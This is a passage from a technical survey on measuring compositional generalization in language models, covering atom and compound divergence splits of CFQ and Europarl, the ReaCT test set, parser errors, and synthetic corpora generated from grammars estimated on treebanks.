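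Even trained models did not treat idioms as single units. When Dankers and colleagues placed idioms among ten random words, the models translated nearly all the idioms literally. For example, "out of the blue" became "uit het blauwe". The models rarely made this mistake in ordinary sentences.

Dankers and colleagues conclude that natural language requires different degrees of compositionality. In SCAN, as in arithmetic, the meaning of a part never depends on what surrounds it. Such local composition is often enough in English too, but not in "She hated bananas and she liked dates", where the first half shows that the dates are fruit. A model that translated the second half on its own would be consistent but might get "dates" wrong. The models they tested could process phrases both locally and globally, but often used the wrong method. They changed translations in response to irrelevant words,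 and they translated idioms word by word.

This is a strong argument against using SCAN's strict rules as the standard for translation. The experiments provide less evidence about compositional generalization in the narrow sense, because the researchers did not withhold any combinations. The substitutivity test also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a model that always translated both "doughnut" and "donut" as "donkey" would pass.

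### Atom and compound divergence

Researchers can test new combinations without writing sentences by withholding those combinations from the training portion of a corpus. The French adjective test did this for eight nouns. Doing it for a whole corpus requires a way to list the combinations in each sentence and a measure of how much they differ between the training and test data.

Keysers and colleagues developed such a measure for CFQ, their set of generated database questions. They call the basic elements of an example its atoms and the combinations of those elements its compounds. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Both sets contain the same names, verbs and question patterns but combine them differently. In CFQ itself,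 the atoms are the rules that generate the questions, and the compounds are groups of rules that apply together.

For each atom or compound k, let p be its share of all the atoms or compounds in the training data, and q its share in the test data. The divergence is

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

where α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when training and test have nothing in common.

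Take two items with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in training and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test. If they are atoms, the sum is

√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

so the atom divergence is 0.40. If they are compounds, the sum is

0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 ≈ 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847

and the compound divergence is only 0.15. The next table adds two cases in which an item is missing from training.

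| Shares in training | Shares in test | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two values of α reflect different aims. Atoms should be equally common in training and test, so that the test is not hard just because some words are rare. For compounds, whether the model has seen them at all matters more than how often. If α were 0, the sum would be exactly the share of test compounds that also occur in training, and an α of 0.1 gives approximately that share.

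Small compounds are often parts of larger ones, so including both could count the same thing twice. Keysers and colleagues therefore give a compound less weight if it nearly always occurs inside the same larger compound.

A program then builds the split one example at a time, choosing each example to keep both divergences close to their targets. For a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split, the targets are the highest possible compound divergence and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. The MCD splits of CFQ have a compound divergence of about 0.7. A split that withholds whole query patterns has a compound divergence of just 0.008, because the withheld patterns consist mostly of pieces seen in training.

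Three standard networks scored 97–99% on a random split of CFQ but averaged 15–19% on the MCD splits. On SCAN, the same change of split lowered their scores from about 100% to between 1% and 6%. Accuracy on CFQ dropped steadily as compound divergence rose (R² of 0.81 to 0.88). It was much less closely related to differences in length between training and test (R² of at most 0.22). *-CFQ* (2020) cites evidence that accuracy also falls with compound divergence in architectures designed for compositional generalization.

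*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* calls MCD splits fair because the rules are about equally common in training and test. This standard is weaker than the one Geiger and colleagues proposed, because it ensures that the model has seen every rule but not that the training data show how each rule applies to every kind of phrase.

### Splitting parliamentary proceedings

Keysers and colleagues know the atoms and compounds of every CFQ question because they generated the questions from their own rules. Natural text comes with no record of its atoms and compounds, so Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2023), in *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation*, used the output of a dependency parser, a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and labels the link.

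They began with 300,000 English sentences of up to 30 words from Europarl, the collection of European Parliament proceedings that the French adjective test also used. The parser's output becomes atoms and compounds as follows:

- Atoms are lemmas (the dictionary forms of words) and the labels of dependency relations.
- Compounds consist of a lemma, a relation and a second lemma that depends on the first. "Our vigilance is not partisan", for example, contains (partisan, subject, vigilance) and (vigilance, possessive, our).

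Calculating divergences over every word would have needed too much memory, so Moisio and colleagues left out the 200 most frequent lemmas, from "the" to "then", and all lemmas that occur fewer than ten times. They also dropped compounds with a weight below 0.5. For instance, if a word in a given role depends on the same head 8 times out of 10, its weight is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. This left about 8,000 atoms and 400,000 compounds. The omitted words stay in the sentences but are not used in the calculation.

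The splitting program places one sentence at a time in the training or test set. At each step it tries to maximize

−|c − D_C| − D_A

where D_C and D_A are the current compound and atom divergences and c is the compound divergence the researchers want. They made three splits with low compound divergence (0.10) and three with the maximum of 1.0. Atom divergence was at most 0.01 in all six. Each has about 200,000 training sentences and 22,000 to 37,000 test sentences.

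The researchers then trained Transformers to translate from English into four languages. The table gives average chrF2++ scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with the reference.

| Target language | Low divergence | High divergence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 54.23 | 50.12 | 0.92 |
| French | 60.11 | 57.13 | 0.95 |
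| Greek | 57.05 | 53.77 | 0.94 |
| Finnish | 50.48 | 48.30 | 0.96 |

Scores were 4–8% lower on the high-divergence splits in every language. Moisio and colleagues propose using the ratio alongside the scores as a measure of generalization, because it is less sensitive to how well a system translates overall.

The drop is far smaller than on CFQ, even though the compound divergence is higher. Much of the difference is due to scoring. A translation with one wrong word still gets most of the chrF2++ points, while a query with one wrong symbol gets no credit under exact-match accuracy. A divergence of 1.0 also means only that training and test share none of the compounds included in the calculation, which leaves out many of the word combinations in a test sentence. A new pair of words may also be easy to translate if each word has one usual translation and the order stays the same. The results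 show that new combinations make real translation harder, but they don't show that the effect is weaker than on synthetic data.

The low- and high-divergence splits also have different test sentences, so the high-divergence ones might be harder for reasons other than divergence. Moisio and colleagues ruled out sentence length, since the averages are 17.6 words in one split and 17.3 in the other. They acknowledge that they have not conclusively shown that the splits measure compositional generalization.

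They also measured random splits of the same corpus and found a compound divergence of 0.52 with 30,000 test sentences and 0.60 with 3,000, whereas a random split of CFQ has a divergence of zero. Most combinations of words in real text are rare, so any test set contains many that the training set lacks. Unlike a random split of CFQ, an ordinary test of a translation system therefore already partly tests compositional generalization.

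### Alternatives to parsing the input

*Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Zheng and Lapata, 2022) introduces ReaCT, a test of German-to-English translation. Zheng and Lapata built it without parsers, which can struggle with the messy sentences in large corpora. The training set is an existing corpus of about 160,000 sentence pairs. Zheng and Lapata selected the test sentences from a much larger corpus in three steps.

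They discarded sentences containing any word that occurs fewer than three times in the training data, which left about 1.3 million. For each remaining sentence, they found the smallest number of word sequences from the training data that could be joined to form it, and divided that number by the sentence's length. They kept the 60,000 sentences with the highest values of this ratio, which they call the compositional degree. They then trained ten Transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, and measured how much the models' predictions disagreed for each sentence. After dropping the 2,000 sentences with the most disagreement, which were barely legible, they drew 3,000 from the next 18,000.

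| Candidate sentence | Compositional degree | Disagreement | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "but what can we do about this?" | 2/8 = 0.25 | not measured | no |
| "please report all changes here." | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.054 | no |
| "you have disabled your javascript!" | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.274 | yes |

The first sentence needs just two pieces, "but" and the rest, because the training data contain "what can we do about this?" as a whole. (Punctuation marks count towards the length.)

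ReaCT is more varied than the synthetic benchmarks. Its test sentences contain 638 sequences of three parts of speech that never occur in training, compared with 27 in COGS and 30 in CFQ, although both have several times as many test examples. By Moisio and colleagues' measure, its compound divergence is 0.90. Its atom divergence is 0.32, far above the limit for an MCD split but close to the 0.28 of a random Europarl split with an equally small test set.

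The last selection step makes low scores on ReaCT hard to interpret. It selects sentences that are difficult for Transformers, whatever the reason, so a Transformer's low score is partly a result of the selection. Some sentences might be difficult because they use a known word in an unfamiliar sense, for example, and Zheng and Lapata did not try to filter these out. The selection may also favour other architectures in a comparison. Zheng and Lapata created ReaCT to evaluate a modified version of Dangle, a network that updates its representation of the input as it writes the output and that they had previously tested on synthetic data. They report that the modified network generalized better on ReaCT and on existing benchmarks. This is some evidence that an idea developed on synthetic data can help with real text, but a test set chosen without using Transformers would provide stronger evidence.

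In semantic parsing, researchers don't need to parse the questions, because the outputs are programs with a known grammar. Shaw and colleagues used that grammar to make their TMCD splits of GeoQuery and Spider (the T stands for "target"), leaving the questions as people wrote them. The atoms are symbols in the programs, such as `largest` and `state`, and the compounds are combinations of them, such as `largest` applied to `state`.

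The structure of a program is exact, so a TMCD split has no parsing errors. But it controls only the questions' meaning, not their wording. A test question may express a new query in very familiar words or in an unusual phrasing. The Europarl splits have the opposite limitation, since they control English word combinations but not their translations. Neither method fully separates a failure to understand a new combination from a failure to express one.

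### Errors in the approximate grammar

A split of Europarl is only as accurate as the parse trees used to make it. If the parser attaches a word wrongly, a familiar combination may look new, or a new one may go unnoticed. The risk is greatest if parsers have trouble with new combinations.

Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing*, show that they can. Because rules generate the questions in CFQ, Goodwin and colleagues could write a grammar that gives the correct dependency tree for every question. They trained a leading parser, Stanza, on CFQ splits with different compound divergences. The table shows the percentage of test questions in which Stanza got every link between content words right, and the exact-match accuracy of the best semantic parser from Keysers and colleagues' study.

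| CFQ split | Stanza | Semantic parser |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| MCD1 | 96.6 | 37.4 |
| MCD2 | 71.4 | 8.1 |
| MCD3 | 56.8 | 11.3 |

Scores for individual links were much higher, averaging about 93% on the MCD splits. This figure is more relevant to a Europarl split, which depends on individual links rather than complete trees.

Even so, we can't infer from the CFQ experiment how many errors the Europarl trees contain. Stanza was trained only on the training set of each CFQ split. Moisio and colleagues used a different parser that was already trained, and parsed all the sentences before splitting them. Their parser would have trouble with combinations missing from its own training data, which need not be the ones that ended up in the test set. The CFQ experiment shows that parsing errors are a real danger, but measuring them in Europarl would require checking a sample of the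 trees by hand.

The experiment also shows that compound divergence doesn't reliably predict how hard a split is. The three MCD splits have nearly the same divergence, yet Stanza's score on them ranged from 57% to 97%. Stanza also scored higher at a divergence of 0.4 than at 0.2 or 0.3. The hardest MCD split differed between systems, with Stanza scoring lowest on MCD3 and the semantic parser on MCD2.

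Goodwin and colleagues traced most of Stanza's failures to seven constructions. When they removed every test question containing any of the seven, the score on MCD3 rose from 57% to 93%. The constructions were so common, however, that this eliminated more than half of the test questions.

Several of these constructions occur in questions such as "Was an art director of Palm County a person?", where "was" links two nouns. The training data for MCD2 and MCD3 contain none of three closely related constructions, and Stanza had trouble with all three in the test. The training data for MCD1 contain one of them, and there Stanza handled the other two about as well as everything else. Stanza could also parse phrases like "of Alice, Bob, Carl and Dave" without having seen four names after "of", as long as it had seen three. The difficulty of a new combination therefore depended on whether the training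 data contained something similar, which compound divergence does not measure.

### When divergence helps and when it hurts

In their 2026 study of type diversity, Moisio and colleagues found that accuracy rose with compound divergence, the reverse of what Keysers and colleagues had reported. The average correlation across their variants of SCAN was 0.94 for the held-out verb, 0.96 for the held-out verb phrase and 0.89 for the held-out pattern of three verb phrases. Accuracy also rose with atom divergence, which is supposed to make a test harder.

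Keysers and colleagues started with a fixed pool of questions and divided it in different ways. To raise the divergence, their program had to move combinations out of the training set, so more of the test was new. Moisio and colleagues instead kept the test set the same and added new verbs and structures to the training data. This made the training data less like the test set without making the test any more novel.

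The formula shows why this counts as higher divergence. If the test consists of a single compound that makes up 10% of the compounds in training, the divergence is 1 − 0.1^0.1, or about 0.21. If the researchers add other training material until the compound's share falls to 1%, the divergence rises to 1 − 0.01^0.1, or about 0.37. But the added material may be what the model needs to learn the general rule, as with the extra verbs that helped models with "jump".

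The variety of the training data may help explain both findings. Goodwin and colleagues counted 4,082 distinct syntactic constructions in the training set of their random CFQ split, but only 2,006 to 2,300 in those of the MCD splits, which had the same number of questions. So on CFQ, the splits with the highest divergence had the least varied training data, while in the SCAN variants divergence and variety rose together. In both cases, models did better with more varied training data. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because MCD3 was the hardest MCD split for Stanza even though its training set has the most constructions of the three.

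Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure of how much compositional generalization a split requires. They are right about comparisons between datasets. ReaCT has a divergence of 0.90 and CoGnition 0.47, but ReaCT does not necessarily require more generalization, because the two also differ in vocabulary, variety and size. The measure is more useful for comparing splits of a single corpus, as in the Europarl study, where higher divergence means that more of the test combinations are new.

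Even on Europarl, some of the 4–8% drop from low- to high-divergence splits could come from less varied training data rather than from new combinations in the test set. When training and test sets share no compounds, the training set lacks every combination that appears in the test set, so it is probably less varied than the training set of a low-divergence split. To test this, researchers would need to compare splits whose training sets contain equally many distinct combinations, both overall and for each word.

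## Generating data from grammars estimated on real text

Researchers who split a natural corpus rely on a parser to identify new combinations, and parsers make mistakes. Another option is to estimate a grammar from the parsed corpus and use it to generate new text. The simplest way to estimate the grammar is to count how often each rule occurs in a treebank, a collection of sentences with their parse trees. If 400 of a treebank's 1,000 noun phrases consist of a determiner and a noun, the rule for that pattern gets a probability of 0.4.

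A grammar estimated on real text is a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), like the one behind COGS, but its rules and probabilities come from the text. The researcher knows the tree that produced each generated sentence and can compute the sentence's probability. Some methods take only a few statistics from real text, while others take the grammar, the vocabulary or the meanings of the sentences.

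### Matching surface statistics

PCFG SET, an artificial language of string operations, takes little from real text beyond the lengths of sentences and the depths of their parse trees. Its designers parsed the English half of a translation corpus and recorded each sentence's length and tree depth. They generated a large sample of expressions with random rule probabilities, then selected a subset in which each combination of length and depth was about as common as in the English sentences. Finally, they estimated the rule probabilities from that subset.

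Everything else in PCFG SET is invented, including its ten operations and 520 letter-like symbols. Any operation can apply to any string, so the data has no equivalent of the restrictions on which English words go together.

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) match a different property of real text, the uneven frequency of words. They wrote a grammar by hand, with symbols such as Subject, Verb and Object, and drew its words from a distribution in which a few are very common and most are rare. To check whether the data are realistic enough, they compared models trained on the data with OLMo-1B, a language model trained on real text.

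### A grammar without words

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Martins and colleagues (2026) took the rules from real text but left out the words. They counted the rules in part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text that includes *Wall Street Journal* articles. After merging similar categories, they had 2,664 rules that end in word classes such as noun and determiner. Their program replaces each word class with one of 512 integers, so one noun might be 17 and another 305. A model trained on these sequences of integers can learn about phrase structure but not English words.

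A grammar whose rules come from English can still generate text that doesn't look like English. The generated sequences average about 349 tokens, even though the program limits the depth of each tree. A grammar estimated by plain counting produces sentences whose average length matches the treebank's, so the extra length probably comes from later changes to the grammar. One likely cause is that the researchers dropped every rule containing a silent element, such as the unspoken subject of "leave" in "she wants to leave". Many of these rules are short, and removing them makes the longer rules more probable.

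Veitsman and colleagues tested whether training on such data helps a model learn real language afterwards. They trained small GPT-2 models on the integer sequences and then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese text. The first stage lowered the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token. With the most helpful data, a model needed only about 60% as many tokens to match the final loss of a model that skipped the first stage.

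This benefit had little to do with English, since piano music helped about as much as the grammar. Making some integers much more common than others, as some words are, made no difference. The lower loss did not reliably improve scores on tests of grammar and comprehension. On the tests of syntax, no type of data added more than two points. English Wikipedia lowered the loss much further than any of the artificial data and raised the average test scores by a little over one point.

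These results concern training on generated data. A generated corpus that is a poor substitute for English in training could still be useful for comparing models.

### State splitting

A grammar estimated by counting loses information about which words go together. Suppose half the sentences in a corpus are "dogs bark" and the other half are "cats purr". Counting gives this grammar:

```
S → N V
N → dogs (0.5)  |  cats (0.5)
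V → bark (0.5)  |  purr (0.5)
```

A context-free rule rewrites V in the same way whatever surrounds it, so the choice of verb can't depend on the noun. The grammar therefore gives "cats bark" a probability of 0.25, the same as "dogs bark", although "cats bark" never occurs in the corpus. State splitting addresses this by dividing a symbol into several subsymbols:

```
S → N1 V1 (0.5)  |  N2 V2 (0.5)
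N1 → dogs        V1 → bark
N2 → cats        V2 → purr
```

These rules are still context-free, but the first one now chooses a kind of noun and a kind of verb together. In this tiny example, the new grammar reproduces the corpus perfectly. A real vocabulary has far more words than a grammar can have subsymbols, so many words have to share a subsymbol. If N1 covers all animals, V1 covers all the sounds they make, and "cats" and "dogs" are equally common, then "cats bark" is again as likely as "dogs bark", though both are more likely than "tables bark".

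Petrov, Barrett and colleagues (2006), in *Learning Accurate, Compact, and Interpretable Tree Annotation*, developed a way to learn subsymbols automatically. Their purpose was to improve parsing. A treebank labels a phrase as a noun phrase but doesn't say which kind of noun phrase it is, so their program has to work out the kinds by repeating three steps:

1. It splits every symbol in two and makes the probabilities of the two halves slightly different at random, so that they can specialise.
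2. For each phrase in the treebank, it computes how likely each subsymbol is, given the words in the phrase and the rest of the tree. It uses these values as fractional counts to estimate new rule probabilities, and repeats this step several times.
3. It reverses the half of the new splits that do least to make the treebank more probable.

The third step limits the grammar's size. After six rounds the grammar had 1,043 symbols, compared with 6,273 if the program had kept every split, and it parsed just as accurately. Proper nouns ended up with 62 subsymbols, while the comma kept a single symbol. The F1 score for identifying phrases rose from about 63% with the original symbols to about 90%.

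Many of the subsymbols are easy to interpret. In one of the grammars, the most frequent words in one class of proper nouns are "New", "San" and "Wall", and those in another class are "York", "Francisco" and "Street". A rule that joins the two classes makes "San Francisco" much more likely than it would be in an unsplit grammar. But it also allows "Wall Francisco", because the word drawn from one class doesn't depend on the word drawn from the other.

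### A corpus of 7.5 million generated sentences

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, used state splitting to generate enough text to train language models. They started with 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books, the most their computer's memory could handle. Five rounds of splitting and merging turned the original 96 symbols into 718. The resulting grammar has about 2.5 million rules, 2.2 million of which only introduce a word from its vocabulary of 54,497. They sampled 7.5 million training sentences from this grammar, each 6 to 25 words long.

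One generated sentence, "It met Calvin's lips and closed the wind", has ordinary English syntax but makes little sense. Others, such as "Josh kept departing thirty hundred alibis no king", are ungrammatical.

Jumelet and Zuidema compared this corpus with the original sentences and with text from an unsplit grammar in three ways:

- **Word frequency.** In natural text, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/(r + β)^α, a relation known as Zipf's law. All three corpora follow it with nearly the same α and β, though the real sentences deviate from it more. This is a weak test of state splitting, since the unsplit grammar passes it too.
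- **Sentence length.** Both grammars produce too many short sentences, but the split grammar comes closer to the original distribution. Jumelet and Zuidema could have selected sentences to match the original lengths, but the corpus would then no longer have followed the grammar's probabilities.
- **Word sequences.** They measured how well the frequencies of sequences of words correlate with those in the original text. For sequences of two or more words, the split grammar did better than the unsplit one. It had therefore kept some of the information about which words go together.

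### How close models came to the optimum

Because the source of the text is known, Jumelet and Zuidema could compare language models with the best possible predictions. They used perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln P(wᵢ | context) )

where P is the probability that the model gives to the word that actually occurs. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/100 has a perplexity of 100, as if it were guessing among 100 equally likely words. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity for real English. For text sampled from a grammar, the grammar's own probabilities give the lowest value that any model can expect to reach.

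The calculation depends on the type of model. A causal model predicts each word from the words before it. The grammar's probability for a given next word is the total probability of all sentences that start with the words so far followed by that word, divided by the total probability of all sentences that start with the words so far.

A masked model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. For this case, Jumelet and Zuidema derived the formula

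P(w | rest) = Σⱼ P(j | rest) · P(w | j)

where j ranges over the symbols that could fill the gap. Suppose the rest of the sentence makes the gap 80% likely to be an N1 and 20% likely to be an N2. If N1 produces "dog" 5% of the time and N2 produces it 1% of the time, the probability of "dog" is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.042. The formula works because the choice of word in a context-free grammar depends only on the symbol directly above it.

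They trained small versions of five well-known Transformers on the generated text.

| Model | Type | Lowest possible perplexity | Perplexity reached | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | masked | 63.9 | 71.9 | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa | masked | 63.9 | 71.8 | 12.4% |
| DeBERTa | masked | 63.9 | 71.1 | 11.3% |
| GPT-2 | causal | 183.1 | 192.8 | 5.3% |
| OPT | causal | 183.1 | 194.2 | 6.1% |

The causal models came closer to the optimum, although their task is harder in absolute terms. They also kept improving as the training set grew, while the masked models stopped improving at about 500,000 sentences. The causal figures are less certain because Jumelet and Zuidema used a sample of only 1,100 words, as the calculation was so slow. The limits on sentence length also make the bound slightly inexact for this corpus, because a model can learn that no sentence ends before its sixth word, which isn't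 true of the grammar.

As another check on the generated text, they trained DeBERTa and GPT-2 on the 500,000 original sentences. The perplexities were 41.1 and 115.0, far below the 71.1 and 192.8 on the generated text, even though the models had a fifteenth as many training sentences. Most of this difference comes from the text rather than the models, because even a perfect causal model would have a perplexity of 183.1 on the generated text. The grammar doesn't capture all the ways that words in real sentences help predict one another.

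Knowing the grammar that generated the data also helps researchers test explanations of how a model works. Jumelet and Zuidema trained a simple classifier to identify each word's part of speech from DeBERTa's internal representations, and it was about 90% accurate on words it had not been trained on. The classifier did worse on words where DeBERTa's predictions were further from the grammar's probabilities (a correlation of −0.51). Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that a model must represent parts of speech to predict well, though a correlation can't establish that. They could not have measured this correlation on real text, because its true probabilities are unknown.

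### Natural meanings in designed languages

Jumelet and Zuidema's sentences have trees but no meanings for a model to translate them into. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) took meanings from a natural corpus and expressed them in languages whose grammars they designed. They studied action nominal constructions, which express an event as a noun phrase, as in "John's destruction of the city". Languages build these phrases in different ways, and Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld wanted to know whether language models more easily learn the patterns that are common among the world's languages.

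Their source was a 100-million-word English corpus. They used a parser to reduce its sentences to verbs and their participants, leaving out details such as adjectives and auxiliary verbs. One grammar converted the reduced sentences into formal representations of their meanings. Another 96 grammars then expressed the same meanings in 96 artificial languages. These are some examples from one language:

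| Original sentence | Reduced English | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|
| I eat an apple. | I eats apple | I eats appleca |
| He is looking for a book. | He lookfors book | He lookfors bookca |
| John's destruction of the city shocked everyone. | Johnge destroynmz cityob shocks everyone | Johnge destroying cityob shocks everyoneca |

In this language, "-ca" marks the object of a verb, "-ge" marks a possessor, and "-ob" marks the thing destroyed. The grammars differ in word order, case marking, and how they form subordinate clauses and action nominals. Since all the languages express the same meanings, a difference in how well models learn them should come from the grammar rather than the subject matter.

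Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld trained three GPT-2 models on each language, using about 4.1 million sentences. They then tested whether the models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly different ungrammatical one. The models did so 88.4% of the time on average.

The models' accuracy matched how common patterns are in natural languages fairly well for basic clauses. With subject-verb-object order, accuracy was 94.1% if the grammar marked objects and 89.3% if it marked the subjects of transitive verbs instead. Nine natural languages in the comparison with this order mark objects, and one marks such subjects. The match was weaker for more complex constructions. In one type of language, action nominals look like ordinary noun phrases and subordinate clauses have a special verb form. Models scored 89.7% on the action nominals in these languages, although no natural language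 in the sample has this combination.

The English source may have influenced this result, because all 96 languages have the same pattern of choices between action nominals and subordinate clauses as English. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld acknowledge that this may make grammars closer to English easier to learn, and they have not tested other source languages.

Their study doesn't measure compositional generalization, because they withheld no combinations from training. Their method does produce pairs of sentences and meanings, as a test like SCAN requires, and people rather than rules determined which events and participants go together. But it also makes the meanings much simpler than those of the original sentences.

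### Realism and control

Generating data from grammars estimated on real text avoids one of the main objections to SCAN, its tiny size. Jumelet and Zuidema's corpus has thousands of times as many words as SCAN and a great variety of phrases, yet researchers know exactly how it was produced. Such a corpus could show whether a failure on SCAN or COGS persists when the training data are as large and varied as a natural corpus.

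Parser errors matter less when researchers generate a corpus than when they split a natural one, because each sentence is generated from its tree, so the tree is correct by definition. An error in the original parses can still give the grammar a rule that English doesn't have. This makes the text less natural but doesn't reduce the researcher's control over it.

The missing properties of natural text are a more serious problem. Jumelet and Zuidema say that more work is needed on which differences between artificial and natural data affect whether results carry over. The loss of links between words could easily affect a test of compositional generalization. If a corpus contains "dogs bark" but hardly ever "cats bark", a model can do well by memorizing pairs. If a grammar combines words more freely, memorizing pairs works less well, and the model is more likely to learn a general rule. Models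 might therefore generalize better from the generated corpus than from the real text the grammar was estimated on, in which case a high score would overestimate their ability on real language.

Researchers could investigate this by varying the number of rounds of state splitting. Each round restores some of the links between words, so a result that stays the same from the unsplit grammar to the most finely split one is less likely to depend on those links. This would not help with properties that no such grammar captures, such as connections between sentences. For those, researchers need a comparison with models trained on real text, like the one Rohweder and colleagues make with OLMo-1B.

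### What a SCAN-style split would require

Neither Veitsman and colleagues nor Jumelet and Zuidema withheld particular combinations from training. To turn a corpus like theirs into a test like SCAN or COGS, researchers would have to choose a combination, such as a subject with a prepositional phrase, and remove every training sentence that contains it. They would have to define the combination with the treebank's original symbols, because state splitting can give subjects and objects different subsymbols, and then no single noun phrase rule applies to both. Each subsymbol belongs to one original symbol, so converting them back is easy.

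Ambiguity makes it harder to remove the combination completely. The tree used to generate a sentence is known, but the same words may have other possible trees, and one of these may contain the withheld combination. In their analyses of the models, Jumelet and Zuidema considered only the tree that produced each sentence. A strict split would also have to exclude sentences with another likely tree that contains the combination.

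The size of the corpus is also a problem. A combination that occurs in one of every 100,000 sentences should occur about 75 times in 7.5 million, and the probability that it would be absent by chance is e⁻⁷⁵, or about 10⁻³³. A model that learns the statistics of the corpus well should therefore treat the combination as one the language does not allow. This is a stronger version of Jabbar and colleagues' objection that a learner is right to avoid "the asleep cat". A fairer test would use combinations so rare that their absence is unsurprising. A combination expected to occur once on average, for example, will be missing from 37% of corpora of this size.

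Researchers can still generate as many test sentences with a rare combination as they need by changing the estimated probabilities. This can also improve training data. *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) describes experiments with grammars that generate meaning representations, which a model then turns into sentences for extra training data. A grammar that gave all rules for a symbol the same probability worked much better than one with probabilities estimated from the training set, largely because it produced a wider range of structures.

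A SCAN-style test also needs correct outputs. Researchers could write an interpretation rule for each grammar rule, as Lake and Baroni did for SCAN, but a grammar with more than 270,000 rules for combining phrases would first have to be simplified. An induced synchronous grammar like NQG's would supply the outputs, but only for a corpus that already includes outputs. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld's method avoids both problems by starting with the meanings. Researchers could also test without meanings, by checking whether a language model gives a sentence with the withheld combination a higher probability than a similar sentence that breaks a rule of the grammar.

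To find out whether the results hold for natural language, researchers would then have to split the original parsed sentences in the same way and train the same models on both corpora. The corpora would share their vocabulary and categories, so a difference in results would be easier to explain than one between SCAN and GeoQuery. However, the parses of the real sentences would still contain errors.
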